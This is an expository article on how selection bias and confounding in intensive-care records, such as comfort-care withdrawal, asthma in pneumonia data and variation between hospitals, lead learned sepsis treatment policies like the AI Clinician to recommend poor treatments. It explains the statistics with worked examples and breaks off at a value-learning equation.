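# Selection bias in hospital records and the failure of learned treatment policies at other hospitals

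## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

A treatment policy is a rule for choosing a treatment based on a patient's hospital records. Some policies are written protocols, and others are learned by software from the records of past patients. Much of the work on learned policies concerns intensive care, where staff and monitors record a patient's condition around the clock and where trials have settled few questions. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, report that 9% of intensive-care treatment recommendations rest on randomised trials. But hospitals already hold records of many patients whom doctors treated in different ways.

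Hospital staff decide whom to admit, whom to treat and what to measure, and these decisions can create patterns in the records that look like treatment effects. A policy learned at one hospital (the source hospital) may rely on such a pattern and then recommend poor treatments at another (the target hospital), where staff decide differently.

### Policies and prediction models

A prediction model estimates how likely an outcome is. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* mentions two sepsis models, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System and the Epic Sepsis Model. Both flag patients at risk, and a clinician then decides how to respond.

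A treatment policy has to do more than predict risk, because a high risk of death does not reveal which treatment would lower it. Two patients may each have a 40% risk, and another litre of fluid might save one but cause fluid to build up in the other's lungs. Martin-Loeches and Zhang (2026), in *Precision medicine in sepsis*, also distinguish between predicting that a patient will get worse and predicting that a treatment will help. The distinction is less clear for some tools. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* groups policies with software that forecasts how much fluid a patient will need or whether the circulation will respond to fluid.

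Policies are also harder to check than forecasts. Researchers can check a forecast of death once the patient dies or goes home. But if a policy would have given a patient less fluid than the doctors did, nobody knows how that patient would have done with less. Researchers have to estimate that from the old records, which is called off-policy evaluation.

### One patient with sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that arises when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. Blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure drops, and the organs receive too little blood. In addition to giving antibiotics, doctors restore circulation in two main ways. Intravenous fluids, mostly salt solutions, refill the vessels, and vasopressors, such as noradrenaline, narrow them to raise the pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional order as at least 30 millilitres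 of fluid per kilogram of body weight (about two litres for a 70-kilogram adult), followed by vasopressors if the pressure stays too low. Doctors still disagree about how to balance the two, because excess fluid collects in the tissues and harms the organs.

*Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis* (Komorowski, 2019) shows the record of one such patient in the form a learning algorithm uses, divided into four-hour blocks. In the first block the patient is in state 116, a label for one group of patients with similar measurements, and receives at most 50 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor. In the second block the patient is still in state 116 and receives about the same amount of fluid, but also a moderate dose of a vasopressor. In the next two blocks the patient is in state 709 and then state 313, and receives somewhat more fluid and no vasopressor.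 In the fifth block the patient is in state 191 and receives neither. The record ends with the patient's death, which is scored −100.

The state is the patient's recorded condition, the action is the treatment given in that block, and the reward is the score for what followed. This patient's rewards are zero until the last. The score depended on survival to 90 days, so the patient did not necessarily die within hours of the fifth block. Komorowski notes the awkward result that the last recorded treatment is credited or blamed for an outcome that it may have influenced little.

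The patient was in state 116 twice and received a different treatment each time. Treatment varied in this way across thousands of patients, and the behaviour policy describes the overall pattern that clinicians followed in the recorded data. It is written π<sub>b</sub>(a | s), the share of patients in state s to whom clinicians gave action a.

### Three ways to learn a policy

The simplest method copies the clinicians. Software learns to predict which treatment doctors gave in each state, then recommends that treatment. For state 116, it would recommend whatever doctors did most often. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* points out that this kind of learning ignores how the patients fared. At best, it reproduces the source hospital's usual practice, including its mistakes.

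A second method estimates treatment effects. Let Y(1) be a patient's outcome with a vasopressor and Y(0) the outcome without it. For patients with characteristics x, the average effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], and the policy gives the drug when this difference favours it. Only one of these outcomes is observed for each patient, so the analyst estimates the other from similar patients whom doctors treated differently. This works only if the record contains everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and if enough recorded patients of each kind received each treatment, a condition called support.

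The third method, offline reinforcement learning, deals with whole sequences of decisions. Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error, which would be unacceptable with patients, so the offline version learns only from stored records. For each state and action, it estimates an action value, Q, which is the total future reward expected after that action in that state. The learned policy then picks the action with the highest Q. A dose that does little at once can still score well if it tends to lead to states from which patients recover.

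Komorowski preferred this third method for sepsis because doctors treating it give a dose, watch the response and adjust, whereas causal inference, he said, focuses on a single decision. But statisticians also have causal methods for treatments that change over time, and Zhao (2026) lists several in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. Zhao also warns against assuming that the mathematical framework of reinforcement learning solves the problem of sicker patients getting different drugs.

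### The design of the AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that used offline reinforcement learning to choose doses of fluid and vasopressor. Newer systems use other algorithms, but this one's design is simple enough to follow from end to end.

The data came from 17,083 intensive-care admissions of adults with sepsis at one teaching hospital in Boston. The team learned policies from 80% of the admissions and used the other 20% to choose among 500 candidates. They then tested the chosen policy on data from other hospitals, a step called external validation.

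Each four-hour block had 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and urine output. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar values, and these groups became the states. The algorithm gave all the variables equal weight. Komorowski concedes in his thesis that a clinician would care far more about blood pressure than about magnesium, and that some large states mixed patients whose illnesses were of quite different severity.

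The actions were combinations of five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, 25 in all. Komorowski gives the ranges, and also how often the Boston clinicians used each level:

| Level | Fluid in four hours (mL) | Share of blocks | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) | Share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 23% | none | 83% |
| 2 | up to 50 | 19% | up to 0.08 | 4% |
| 3 | 50–180 | 20% | 0.08–0.22 | 4% |
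| 4 | 180–530 | 19% | 0.22–0.45 | 4% |
| 5 | over 530 | 19% | over 0.45 | 5% |

Support was a concern from the start because there were so few blocks at each vasopressor dose. The team counted how often patients in a given state, on a given treatment, moved to each other state, and discarded the rarest moves so that the policy could choose only treatments that clinicians had used with some frequency. This limit was loose. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reported that more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, at most 5% had received it.

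The algorithm received a reward of +100 if a patient survived to 90 days and −100 if the patient died, with no intermediate rewards. Rewarding a normal blood pressure would have given it much more to learn from, but nobody knows the best pressure for a given patient, and in some trials treatments that improved such short-term measures made survival worse. On average, the learned policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given.

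### The public databases

The Boston records come from MIMIC-III, a database open to researchers who complete an ethics course and sign a data agreement. It covers 61,532 intensive-care admissions between 2001 and 2012, all at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. It contains vital signs, laboratory tests, doses of drugs and fluids, diagnosis codes and clinicians' notes, as well as deaths after discharge from US Social Security files. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, uses records from the same hospital.

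The eICU Collaborative Research Database is broader, with more than 200,000 intensive-care stays at 208 US hospitals. It is the public part of an archive that Philips built through its remote-monitoring service. It contains much the same kinds of data as MIMIC, but the quality of recording varies greatly between hospitals.

AmsterdamUMCdb covers a single Dutch university hospital. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* presents a policy for steroid doses learned from 3,051 sepsis admissions at the same hospital. The policy's recommendations matched what the doctors had done 63% of the time. This rate of agreement is called concordance. High concordance means that a policy stays close to local practice, which is reassuring only if local practice was good.

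Two of the three databases, then, reflect the habits of one hospital each.

### Confounders, selection and spurious associations

A confounder affects both which treatment a patient receives and how the patient fares. Severity of illness is an obvious example. Doctors treat sicker patients differently, which can distort comparisons between treatments. This distortion is called confounding by indication.

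A small causal diagram shows the problem. It has three variables, *severity*, *vasopressor* and *death*, with arrows from causes to effects. One arrow runs from severity to vasopressor, since doctors give the drug to the sickest patients, and another runs from severity to death. The arrow from vasopressor to death represents the effect that must be estimated to learn a good policy. In the records, however, severity also links vasopressor to death, so patients on the drug would die more often even if it did nothing. This link is a spurious association, meaning one that does not come from one variable causing the other. Comparing only equally sick patients removes it only as far as the records capture how sick they were. If patient states mix mild and severe cases, part of the spurious association remains.

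In most runs by critics of the AI Clinician, a policy of giving neither drug to anyone scored higher than the real clinicians. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate relied only on patients who had received neither drug, and that these were the healthiest. Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. In *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, patients on more intensive herbal dosing improved more, but doctors had intensified treatment more often in sicker patients, who presumably had more room to improve.

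Selection bias is distortion that arises when the patients in the data are not a fair sample of those doctors will use the rule to treat. On the diagram, it adds a fourth word, *recorded*, with arrows pointing to it from whatever determines who enters the data. To test the AI Clinician on other hospitals, Komorowski left out 331 of the 459 intensive-care units in the Philips archive because their drug and fluid records were too sparse. He also excluded patients whose doctors appeared to have given up active treatment, identifying them by a stopped vasopressor and a death within 24 hours of the end of the data. This was sound because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life. But the filter would also remove any patient who died because someone stopped the drug too soon, and Komorowski accepts that it misclassified some patients.

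Even a correct estimate at the source hospital does not settle transportability, which is whether data on one population are enough to compute a causal effect in another.

### Use on patients by late 2026

Learned treatment policies for critical illness have rarely been used to treat patients. Zhao's September 2026 review found that most studies are retrospective and that those in acute care commonly use data from one or two intensive-care databases. For example, the diuretic policy in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) was learned from one centre's data and tested in a simulation. Experiments on people are more common in mobile health, where a policy may decide when to send a reminder to exercise and a bad decision does little harm.

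In 2019 the AI Clinician's developers called it "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They later ran it in shadow mode, showing its recommendations to off-duty doctors who were not treating the patients. Syfrah's *NCT05748301* (2023), a copy of a trial registry entry, describes the next step, a study with the system running in real time at the bedside in four London intensive-care units. Doctors were to record whether they agreed with each suggested dose and whether it would change their prescription. The study had a target of 64 participants and no comparison group, so it could test whether the system was workable but not whether it saved lives. The entry, last updated in February 2023, lists the study's status as unknown.

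In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors respond to such advice without putting patients at risk. They first checked a system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. The advice improved on the original decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult treatment decisions. Those who saw plain recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice.

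Few randomised trials have tested intensive-care decision software of any kind. In *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) identified ten, five of which tested AI systems. Two reported fewer deaths, and both tested models that predict or warn but leave treatment to the staff. Martin-Loeches and Zhang advised in November 2026 that, for now, doctors use treatment-selecting AI only within clinical trials, because a model trained on routine records may recommend what clinicians did rather than what would have worked.

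## How hospital practice creates false links between treatment and outcome

Severity of illness is the most familiar confounder in hospital records, but the hospital itself can be one too. Hospitals differ in which treatments they favour and in how many of their patients die. An analyst who pools their records can mistake a difference between hospitals for an effect of the treatment.

### A harmful drug that looks helpful

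Suppose hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients with kidney disease. Doctors at A give a drug to 80% of them, and doctors at B give it to 20%. Without the drug, 20% of patients die at A and 40% at B, perhaps because B takes in sicker people. The drug adds 5 percentage points to mortality at both hospitals.

| Hospital | Treated patients | Deaths among treated | Untreated patients | Deaths among untreated |
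|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 (25%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| B | 200 | 90 (45%) | 800 | 320 (40%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 290 (29%) | 1,000 | 360 (36%) |

In the pooled records, 29% of the treated patients died, compared with 36% of the untreated, so the drug appears to save seven lives in every hundred. It appears to do so because four-fifths of the treated patients were at hospital A, where fewer patients die with or without the drug. If all 2,000 patients took the drug, 700 would die, compared with 600 if none took it.

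This mistake is easy to correct if the records name the hospital. The analyst compares treated and untreated patients within A and within B separately, and finds the extra 5 points in both. But records often omit the factor that matters. Using data from a single hospital does not avoid the problem, because its wards, shifts and doctors also differ in what they prescribe and which patients they look after.

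### The general formula

Let *a* be the treatment, *x* what the records contain about the patient, and *u* an unrecorded factor, which here is the hospital. *Y* is the outcome, 1 for death and 0 for survival. The records give the average outcome among the patients who actually received treatment *a*:

E[Y | a, x] = Σ<sub>u</sub> E[Y | a, x, u] P(u | a, x)

To choose a treatment, one needs the average outcome if every patient with characteristics *x* received *a*:

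E[Y(a) | x] = Σ<sub>u</sub> E[Y | a, x, u] P(u | x)

This second equation holds if *x* and *u* together cover every confounder, and if some patients at each value of *u* received each treatment.

Both formulas average the same death rates but weight them differently. In the records, 80% of treated patients were at hospital A and 20% were at B, so the average is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 45% = 29%. Half of all patients were at each hospital, so the correct figure is 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 45% = 35%. For untreated patients, the average in the records is 36% and the correct figure is 30%.

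If the drug has the same effect at both hospitals, the error in the pooled comparison equals the difference in untreated mortality between A and B (20% − 40%) multiplied by the difference between treated and untreated patients in the share who were at A (0.8 − 0.2). That comes to −12 points, which turns a true effect of +5 points into an apparent effect of −7. If A treated 62.5% of its patients and B treated 37.5%, the error would be −5 points and the drug would appear to have no effect. The error is zero only if the two hospitals have the same untreated mortality or treat the same share of their patients.

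More records from the same two hospitals would not remove these false links. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) point out in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* that chance associations shrink as a sample grows, but associations that come from the causal structure stay the same size.

Steroid treatment for septic shock is an example of confounding by indication. Soni, Minturn and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Corticosteroid Prescribing Practices for Patients With Septic Shock*, studied 5,322 patients who needed vasopressors. Of those who received steroids early, 45.7% died in hospital, compared with 32.5% of the others. Software trained on these raw death rates would treat steroids as harmful, yet randomised trials suggest that they slightly reduce deaths in the short term. The patients given steroids early were already sicker, averaging 7.3 on a standard scale of organ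 failure, against 6.1 for the rest.

### Who enters the records

Selection can create a false link even without a confounder. Suppose 1,000 people fall ill. Half have a severe form of the illness, and half have a comorbidity (another disease they already had). The two are independent, so each of the four combinations contains 250 people. Of those with severe illness, 40% die, and of those with mild illness, 10% die, whether or not they have the comorbidity. An intensive care unit admits anyone who has severe illness, the comorbidity or both.

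| | Severe illness | Mild illness | Deaths among admitted patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the comorbidity | 250 admitted, 100 die | 250 admitted, 25 die | 125 of 500 (25%) |
| Without the comorbidity | 250 admitted, 100 die | 250 not admitted, 25 die | 100 of 250 (40%) |

Among all 1,000 people, mortality is 25% with or without the comorbidity. In the unit's records, however, the comorbidity appears to cut mortality from 40% to 25%, because patients without it are admitted only if they are severely ill.

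The same thing can happen with a treatment. If everyone with the comorbidity takes a particular drug for it, and nobody else does, the unit's records will show 25% mortality among patients who take the drug and 40% among those who don't.

Hernán and colleagues use causal diagrams to distinguish selection bias from confounding. They give three reasons, apart from chance, why two things can be associated. One may cause the other. The two may share a cause, which produces confounding, as when smoking leads people both to carry matches and to develop lung cancer. Or the analyst may look only at cases with a particular value of something that both affect, such as whether a patient was admitted to hospital. Hernán and colleagues propose reserving the term "selection bias" for this third structure. The shared effect is called a collider because two arrows meet at it on the diagram.

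Berkson showed in 1946 that two diseases can be associated among hospital patients without being associated in the population. This selection problem extends beyond hospital admission. Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Healthcare utilization is a collider* that people have medical records only if they have used healthcare, which depends on money, transport and distance as well as illness.

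In an invented example, gout and rheumatoid arthritis are unrelated among 10,000 patients. Among the 1,427 who attend the rheumatology clinic, however, patients with gout appear to have 0.11 times the risk of rheumatoid arthritis that other patients have. An analyst could make the same mistake without selecting patients by clinic. Counting only gout cases confirmed by a joint-fluid test could have the same effect, because rheumatologists perform most of those tests.

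Adjustment can sometimes remove the false link. In the intensive care example, recording severity is enough, because 40% of severely ill patients die whether or not they have the comorbidity. Adjustment is not possible in the clinic example, because the two diseases under study are what bring patients to the clinic.

Hernán and colleagues define selection bias more narrowly than the usual definition, which covers any unrepresentative sample. Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, build on work that divides the broader problem into two. One is that an estimate may be wrong even for the patients in the data, as it was for the comorbidity. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, stress that such an estimate does not describe a causal effect in any population.

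An estimate may also be right for the patients in the data but wrong for other people. Suppose a drug lowers mortality by 9 percentage points in severe illness and does nothing in mild illness. If two-thirds of admitted patients are severely ill, the average benefit among them is 6 points. Among all 1,000 people, half of whom are severely ill, it is 4.5 points.

Mathur and Shpitser describe a further problem with treatments that affect who enters the data. If a drug given in the emergency department keeps some patients out of intensive care, then which patients appear in the unit's records depends on how widely doctors use the drug. The treated and untreated patients in the unit are then not comparable, even if the emergency doctors chose at random who received the drug.

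### The asthma rule

In the best-known case of a false link in hospital data, the missing factor was the treatment. In the mid-1990s, a US project tested whether software could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the systems produced rules that people could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, according to one of these rules, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

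Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent patients with both straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) gave another reason for their lower death rate, that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that followed the rule that asthma lowers risk would have sent these patients home without the care that was keeping them alive.

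The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. It also treated asthma as protective, but they could see its weight for asthma and change it. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, but they worried about similar links that nobody had noticed, such as one between pregnancy and survival if pregnant women had also received more aggressive care.

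Their caution was justified. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer type of readable model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Asthma again appeared to protect patients, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports the same links in pneumonia records from 78 US hospitals. The odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain.

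*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* points out that whether such a link is a mistake depends on how it is used. The link gives a reasonable forecast for asthma patients who will receive the usual intensive care, but it is useless for deciding whether they need that care.

Lengerich and colleagues also found such patterns in MIMIC, the Boston database used to develop the AI Clinician. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In the most recent version of the data, the risk of death is highest at moderately raised creatinine levels, between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre, and falls at higher levels, where doctors use continuous dialysis more. The risk also rises, as expected, when sodium is above the healthy range, but it drops at about 150 milliequivalents per litre, where doctors give more water and electrolytes.

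Treatment plausibly explains both patterns, though the study does not prove it. Some people with very high creatinine are on long-term dialysis and are not acutely ill, which could account for part of the drop. In either case, a model that used these curves directly as measures of risk would rank some of the sickest patients as relatively safe.

### Tests that doctors order when they are worried

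Doctors order tests partly because of things that never reach the database, such as a patient's poor colour or a nurse's unease. The worry these cause may also lead doctors to start a treatment. That worry is then a confounder, and the test is indirect evidence of it.

The absence of a test is also informative about a patient's risk. In the pneumonia data, patients whose blood urea nitrogen (another measure of kidney function) had not been measured were at lower risk, presumably because they looked well. Heart rate was missing for 91% of patients, and no recorded values fell between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues concluded that whoever entered the data had treated heart rates in that range as normal and coded them as zero.

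Sicker patients have fuller records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, grouped by the scale anaesthetists use to grade general health. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. A researcher who includes only patients with plenty of data will therefore select mostly sick patients.

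This filter can also distort the apparent effect of a drug. Doctors regularly check kidney function in patients on gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. In other patients, they may check it only when something seems wrong. Among patients with a test result, those on gentamicin will then look healthier than the rest, and the drug will appear to be the reason. Here the test selects the patients, as admission to intensive care did in the earlier example.

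### Transfers between hospitals

A transfer takes a patient out of one hospital's records and into another's. *Influence of health insurance on withdrawal of life sustaining treatment* (Malhotra, Shakil and colleagues, 2024) studied 42,111 adults with severe brain injuries at 509 North American trauma centres, and 34.2% had come from another hospital. The share was 40.3% among publicly insured patients, 29.2% among the privately insured and 25.9% among the uninsured. Publicly insured patients were also much older and more often injured in falls, so insurance may not be why more of them were transferred.

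Patients who die before they can be transferred appear only in the first hospital's records. If that hospital started a treatment before the transfer, the treatment will look safer in the receiving hospital's records than it is, because those records omit any patients the treatment killed before they could be moved.

Patients leaving a study can also create a false link between treatment and outcome. Hernán and colleagues describe a study of HIV drugs in which patients may drop out either because of side effects or because they are very ill. Suppose that the drugs do nothing to prevent AIDS. Treated patients who stay despite side effects are less likely to be severely ill, so the treated patients who remain are healthier than the untreated ones who remain, and the drugs seem to work. Randomising the treatment does not prevent this, because the patients leave afterwards. Hospital records that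 stop when a patient is transferred can mislead in the same way, although death registers help because they include deaths wherever they happen.

Researchers may also remove transferred patients unintentionally. In *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*, Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues (2026) used the eICU database, where 26.1% of stays had no score from APACHE, a widely used measure of illness severity. This is partly because the scoring rules exclude readmissions and patients who came from another intensive care unit. Any study that requires the score loses these patients.

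### Withdrawal of life support

Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to limit or stop treatment. *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients* reports that, among patients with brain injury at two Dutch trauma centres, 71% of in-hospital deaths came after doctors withdrew life support. *Limitation of life-sustaining therapies in critically ill patients with COVID-19*, a French-led study, reports that 42% of deaths within 90 days followed a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment. In the North American brain injury data, more than 99.5% of the patients whose doctors decided to withdraw treatment died.

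A decision to limit treatment to comfort care changes the outcome, but severity scores do not include it. Nyambod and colleagues found that 6.5% of patients on full treatment died in hospital, compared with 74.1% of those who had a comfort-care-only order within the first day. The score had predicted 39.6% for the comfort care group. The decision itself does not account for all of the excess, because doctors could see signs of a poor outlook that the score did not include.

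The timing of treatment withdrawal can create a false link between treatment and death. Comfort care usually means stopping vasopressors, so the last entries before death show a zero dose. Software may then associate a zero dose with death, although the decision to let the patient die came first. Komorowski removed some patients from the AI Clinician's data for this reason. Nyambod and colleagues studied comfort care orders entered on the first day. The median time from admission to the order was about 11 hours, and 62.3% of the orders followed an earlier entry for full treatment. In four-hour blocks like the AI Clinician's, a typical patient would have nearly three blocks of active treatment before the change.

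A hospital's general attitude to care can also create a false link between a treatment and survival. If its doctors seldom give up on patients and favour high doses of a certain drug, the drug may appear to have saved patients who survived because their doctors persisted.

Prediction models can reinforce these decisions. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* warns that a model trained on recorded deaths may learn past decisions to limit treatment as well as biological risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital denies ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. More of them may then die, and new records will seem to confirm the prediction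 even if better technology could now save such patients.

### How much practice differs between hospitals

Practice differs widely even among hospitals that share an owner and a records system. Soni and colleagues studied 26 intensive care units in one Pennsylvania health system. The share of septic shock patients who received early steroids ranged from 9.5% to 46.2% across units and from 2.9% to 83.3% across individual doctors.

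Sicker patients were more likely to receive steroids, but this did not explain the variation between units. After adjustment for patient and doctor characteristics, the median odds ratio between units was 1.48. For a typical pair of units, the same patient's odds of receiving steroids were therefore 1.48 times as high in the unit that used them more. Four extra points on the organ failure scale would have raised the odds by about as much.

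Hospitals also differ in how fully they follow official guidance. US hospitals have to report how often they give sepsis patients a required set of early tests and treatments. According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, the average hospital completes the full set in about 49% of cases, and rates vary widely. Some of that variation may come from how staff read the records. Treatment deadlines run from the moment sepsis begins, and in a study at three hospitals, reviewers agreed on that moment in only 36% of cases.

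The formula for two hospitals gives a rough estimate of the error such variation can cause. If two units of equal size differed by 20 points in untreated mortality, as A and B do, and used steroids as often as the highest and lowest users among Pennsylvania's units, the pooled comparison would be wrong by about 9 points. Most units were much closer together, with half using steroids in between 18.5% and 25.7% of patients. Two units at the ends of that narrower range would produce an error of about 2 points. Even that could hide or reverse a modest benefit, although 20 points is a high assumption for the difference in untreated mortality.

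Variation in prescribing can also be useful. If it comes from doctors' habits and their patients are otherwise alike, similar patients receive different treatments, which makes the records more like an experiment. Soni and colleagues found no significant difference in experience, specialty or caseload between doctors who often prescribed steroids and those who seldom did. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not show that the two groups treated similar patients or gave the same care apart from steroids.

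Decisions to limit life support vary at least as much. Across 162 US units in the eICU data, the share of patients with a recorded limit within a day of admission ranged from zero to 27.5%. Nyambod and colleagues weighted the patients to match the units with the most and fewest limits on 12 characteristics, including age and severity of illness. The rate was still 16.5% in the top fifth of units and 5.7% in the bottom fifth. In the COVID-19 study, 12.5% of all patients had treatment limits, but the researchers estimated that most centres' rates would fall between 4.7% and 29.1%.

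Malhotra and colleagues found a median odds ratio of 1.49 between trauma centres for withdrawal of life support after severe brain injury. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-supporting treatment in cervical spinal cord injury* reports a median odds ratio of 1.48 for spinal cord injuries in the neck. In that study, the recorded features of patients and hospitals explained only 5.8% of the variation between hospitals. The rest could reflect local habits or unrecorded differences between patients.

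Some of the most extreme figures probably exaggerate how much care differs between hospitals. *Treatment‐Limiting Decisions in Neurointensive Care* cites a European study of patients who died in intensive care after a brain injury. The share with a recorded decision to limit treatment ranged from 0% to 96% between hospitals. The paper suggests that part of this range comes from different traditions about when and how doctors record such decisions. An analyst who excluded patients with a recorded decision would remove nearly all of these deaths at one hospital and none at another.

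## How a learning algorithm turns a false link into a treatment rule

False links in the records cause harm only when software acts on them, and the kind of error depends on how the software learns. An algorithm that imitates clinicians copies their habits, including those unrelated to treating the illness. An algorithm that estimates the value of each action also uses patient outcomes, so it can attribute to a drug an outcome caused by the severity of the illness or by chance.

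### Copying clinicians without their reasons

A copying learner can match clinicians' decisions closely while ignoring the reasons for them.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. This matches the recorded driving very well. On the road it fails, because the light is a result of braking and stays off until the car brakes. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to watch for pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

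The same thing happened in a driving simulator. de Haan and colleagues cite another team's comparison of two networks, only one of which received the car's recent path. That network was better at predicting the human driver's actions on data kept back from training. The recent path shows what the driver has just been doing, which is usually what the driver does next. But when the network drove the car itself, it covered little more than half the distance of the other network and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4.

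In intensive care, a patient's last dose often predicts the next one. An algorithm that learns to copy doctors' decisions can therefore score well by repeating the past doses it is given, while making little use of the blood pressure readings that led the doctor to choose those doses.

Engineers still have no general solution to causal confusion. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases from driving and robotics and finds that each has needed its own fix. It notes that some researchers attribute the failures to a different process, in which the imitating policy's actions lead it into situations the demonstrator never met. Guo, Dong and colleagues proved that no amount of extra data would remove the shortcut in their own robot system, so they removed the input that made it possible.

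### Less treatment for sicker patients

Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, looked for this kind of fault in a sepsis policy. They trained a copying model, the Medical Decision Transformer, to predict the fluid and vasopressor doses that clinicians gave to adult sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. Its inputs were up to six four-hour blocks of measurements and past doses, and the total reward still to come.

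Ren and Liao's main test used lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Guidelines recommend using lactate to guide resuscitation, so a rise should usually lead to more treatment. In the test patients' records, Ren and Liao set lactate to each of 15 levels in turn and left everything else unchanged. They measured the average size of the recommended treatment at each level, with fluid and vasopressor combined.

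As lactate rose, treatment fell to about 15% below its starting level, then rose partway back at the highest lactate values. The rank correlation between lactate and treatment was −0.67, where +1 would mean that treatment rose at every step. The researchers call this failure toxic mimicry, meaning that the software copies a harmful pattern from the records as if it were good care.

In another test, they lowered the patients' blood pressure, either alone or together with a rise in heart rate and lactate. The combination is more dangerous and calls for a faster increase in vasopressor, but the copying model responded almost identically to both changes. On newer records from the same Boston hospital, it gave lower doses for the combination.

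A comparison model did better, with recommended treatment rising by about 10% as lactate increased (correlation +1.00). This model received no past doses, gave less weight to the treatments that were most common in a given state, and used a conservative learning method, so the experiment cannot show which change helped. The copying model had looked better on the usual measures, with a much smaller error in predicting doses (0.0098 against 0.0742) and a slightly higher estimated value (65.3 against 63.4).

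Ren and Liao attribute the fault to comfort care. Dying patients often have high lactate, and doctors stop vasopressors when they move a patient to comfort care, so the records would link high lactate to falling doses. This explanation is plausible but remains an inference. The records did not label the goal of care, so Ren and Liao could not retrain the model without comfort-care patients to see whether the fault disappeared. Changing lactate alone also creates combinations of measurements that few real patients have, and the lactate result comes from one of five training runs.

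### The evidence on comfort care

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) warns that policies may reproduce the withdrawal of treatment at the end of life. It cites the toxic mimicry audit and *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020), though the latter gives this claim only weak support.

Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 intensive-care admissions. They used the model to simulate what would happen to individual patients under its policy and compared the results with the medical notes. One patient, who had advanced lung cancer and pneumonia, was alive after 90 days in all five simulations. In reality, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care 12 days after the end of the data the model used, and he died shortly afterwards.

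The researchers raise the possibility that the patient's doctors were already aiming for comfort during the recorded period, while the model was still optimizing for survival. They had applied the AI Clinician's filter for comfort-care patients, but he died too late for it to exclude him. A simpler explanation is that the recorded state contained too little about his cancer, which no dose of fluid or vasopressor would have cured.

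If the records include patients receiving comfort care, a copying learner may learn to reduce treatment in the sickest patients, while a value learner could link a zero dose with death and avoid stopping the drug.

### How an error spreads to earlier decisions

A value learner uses this equation:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′)]

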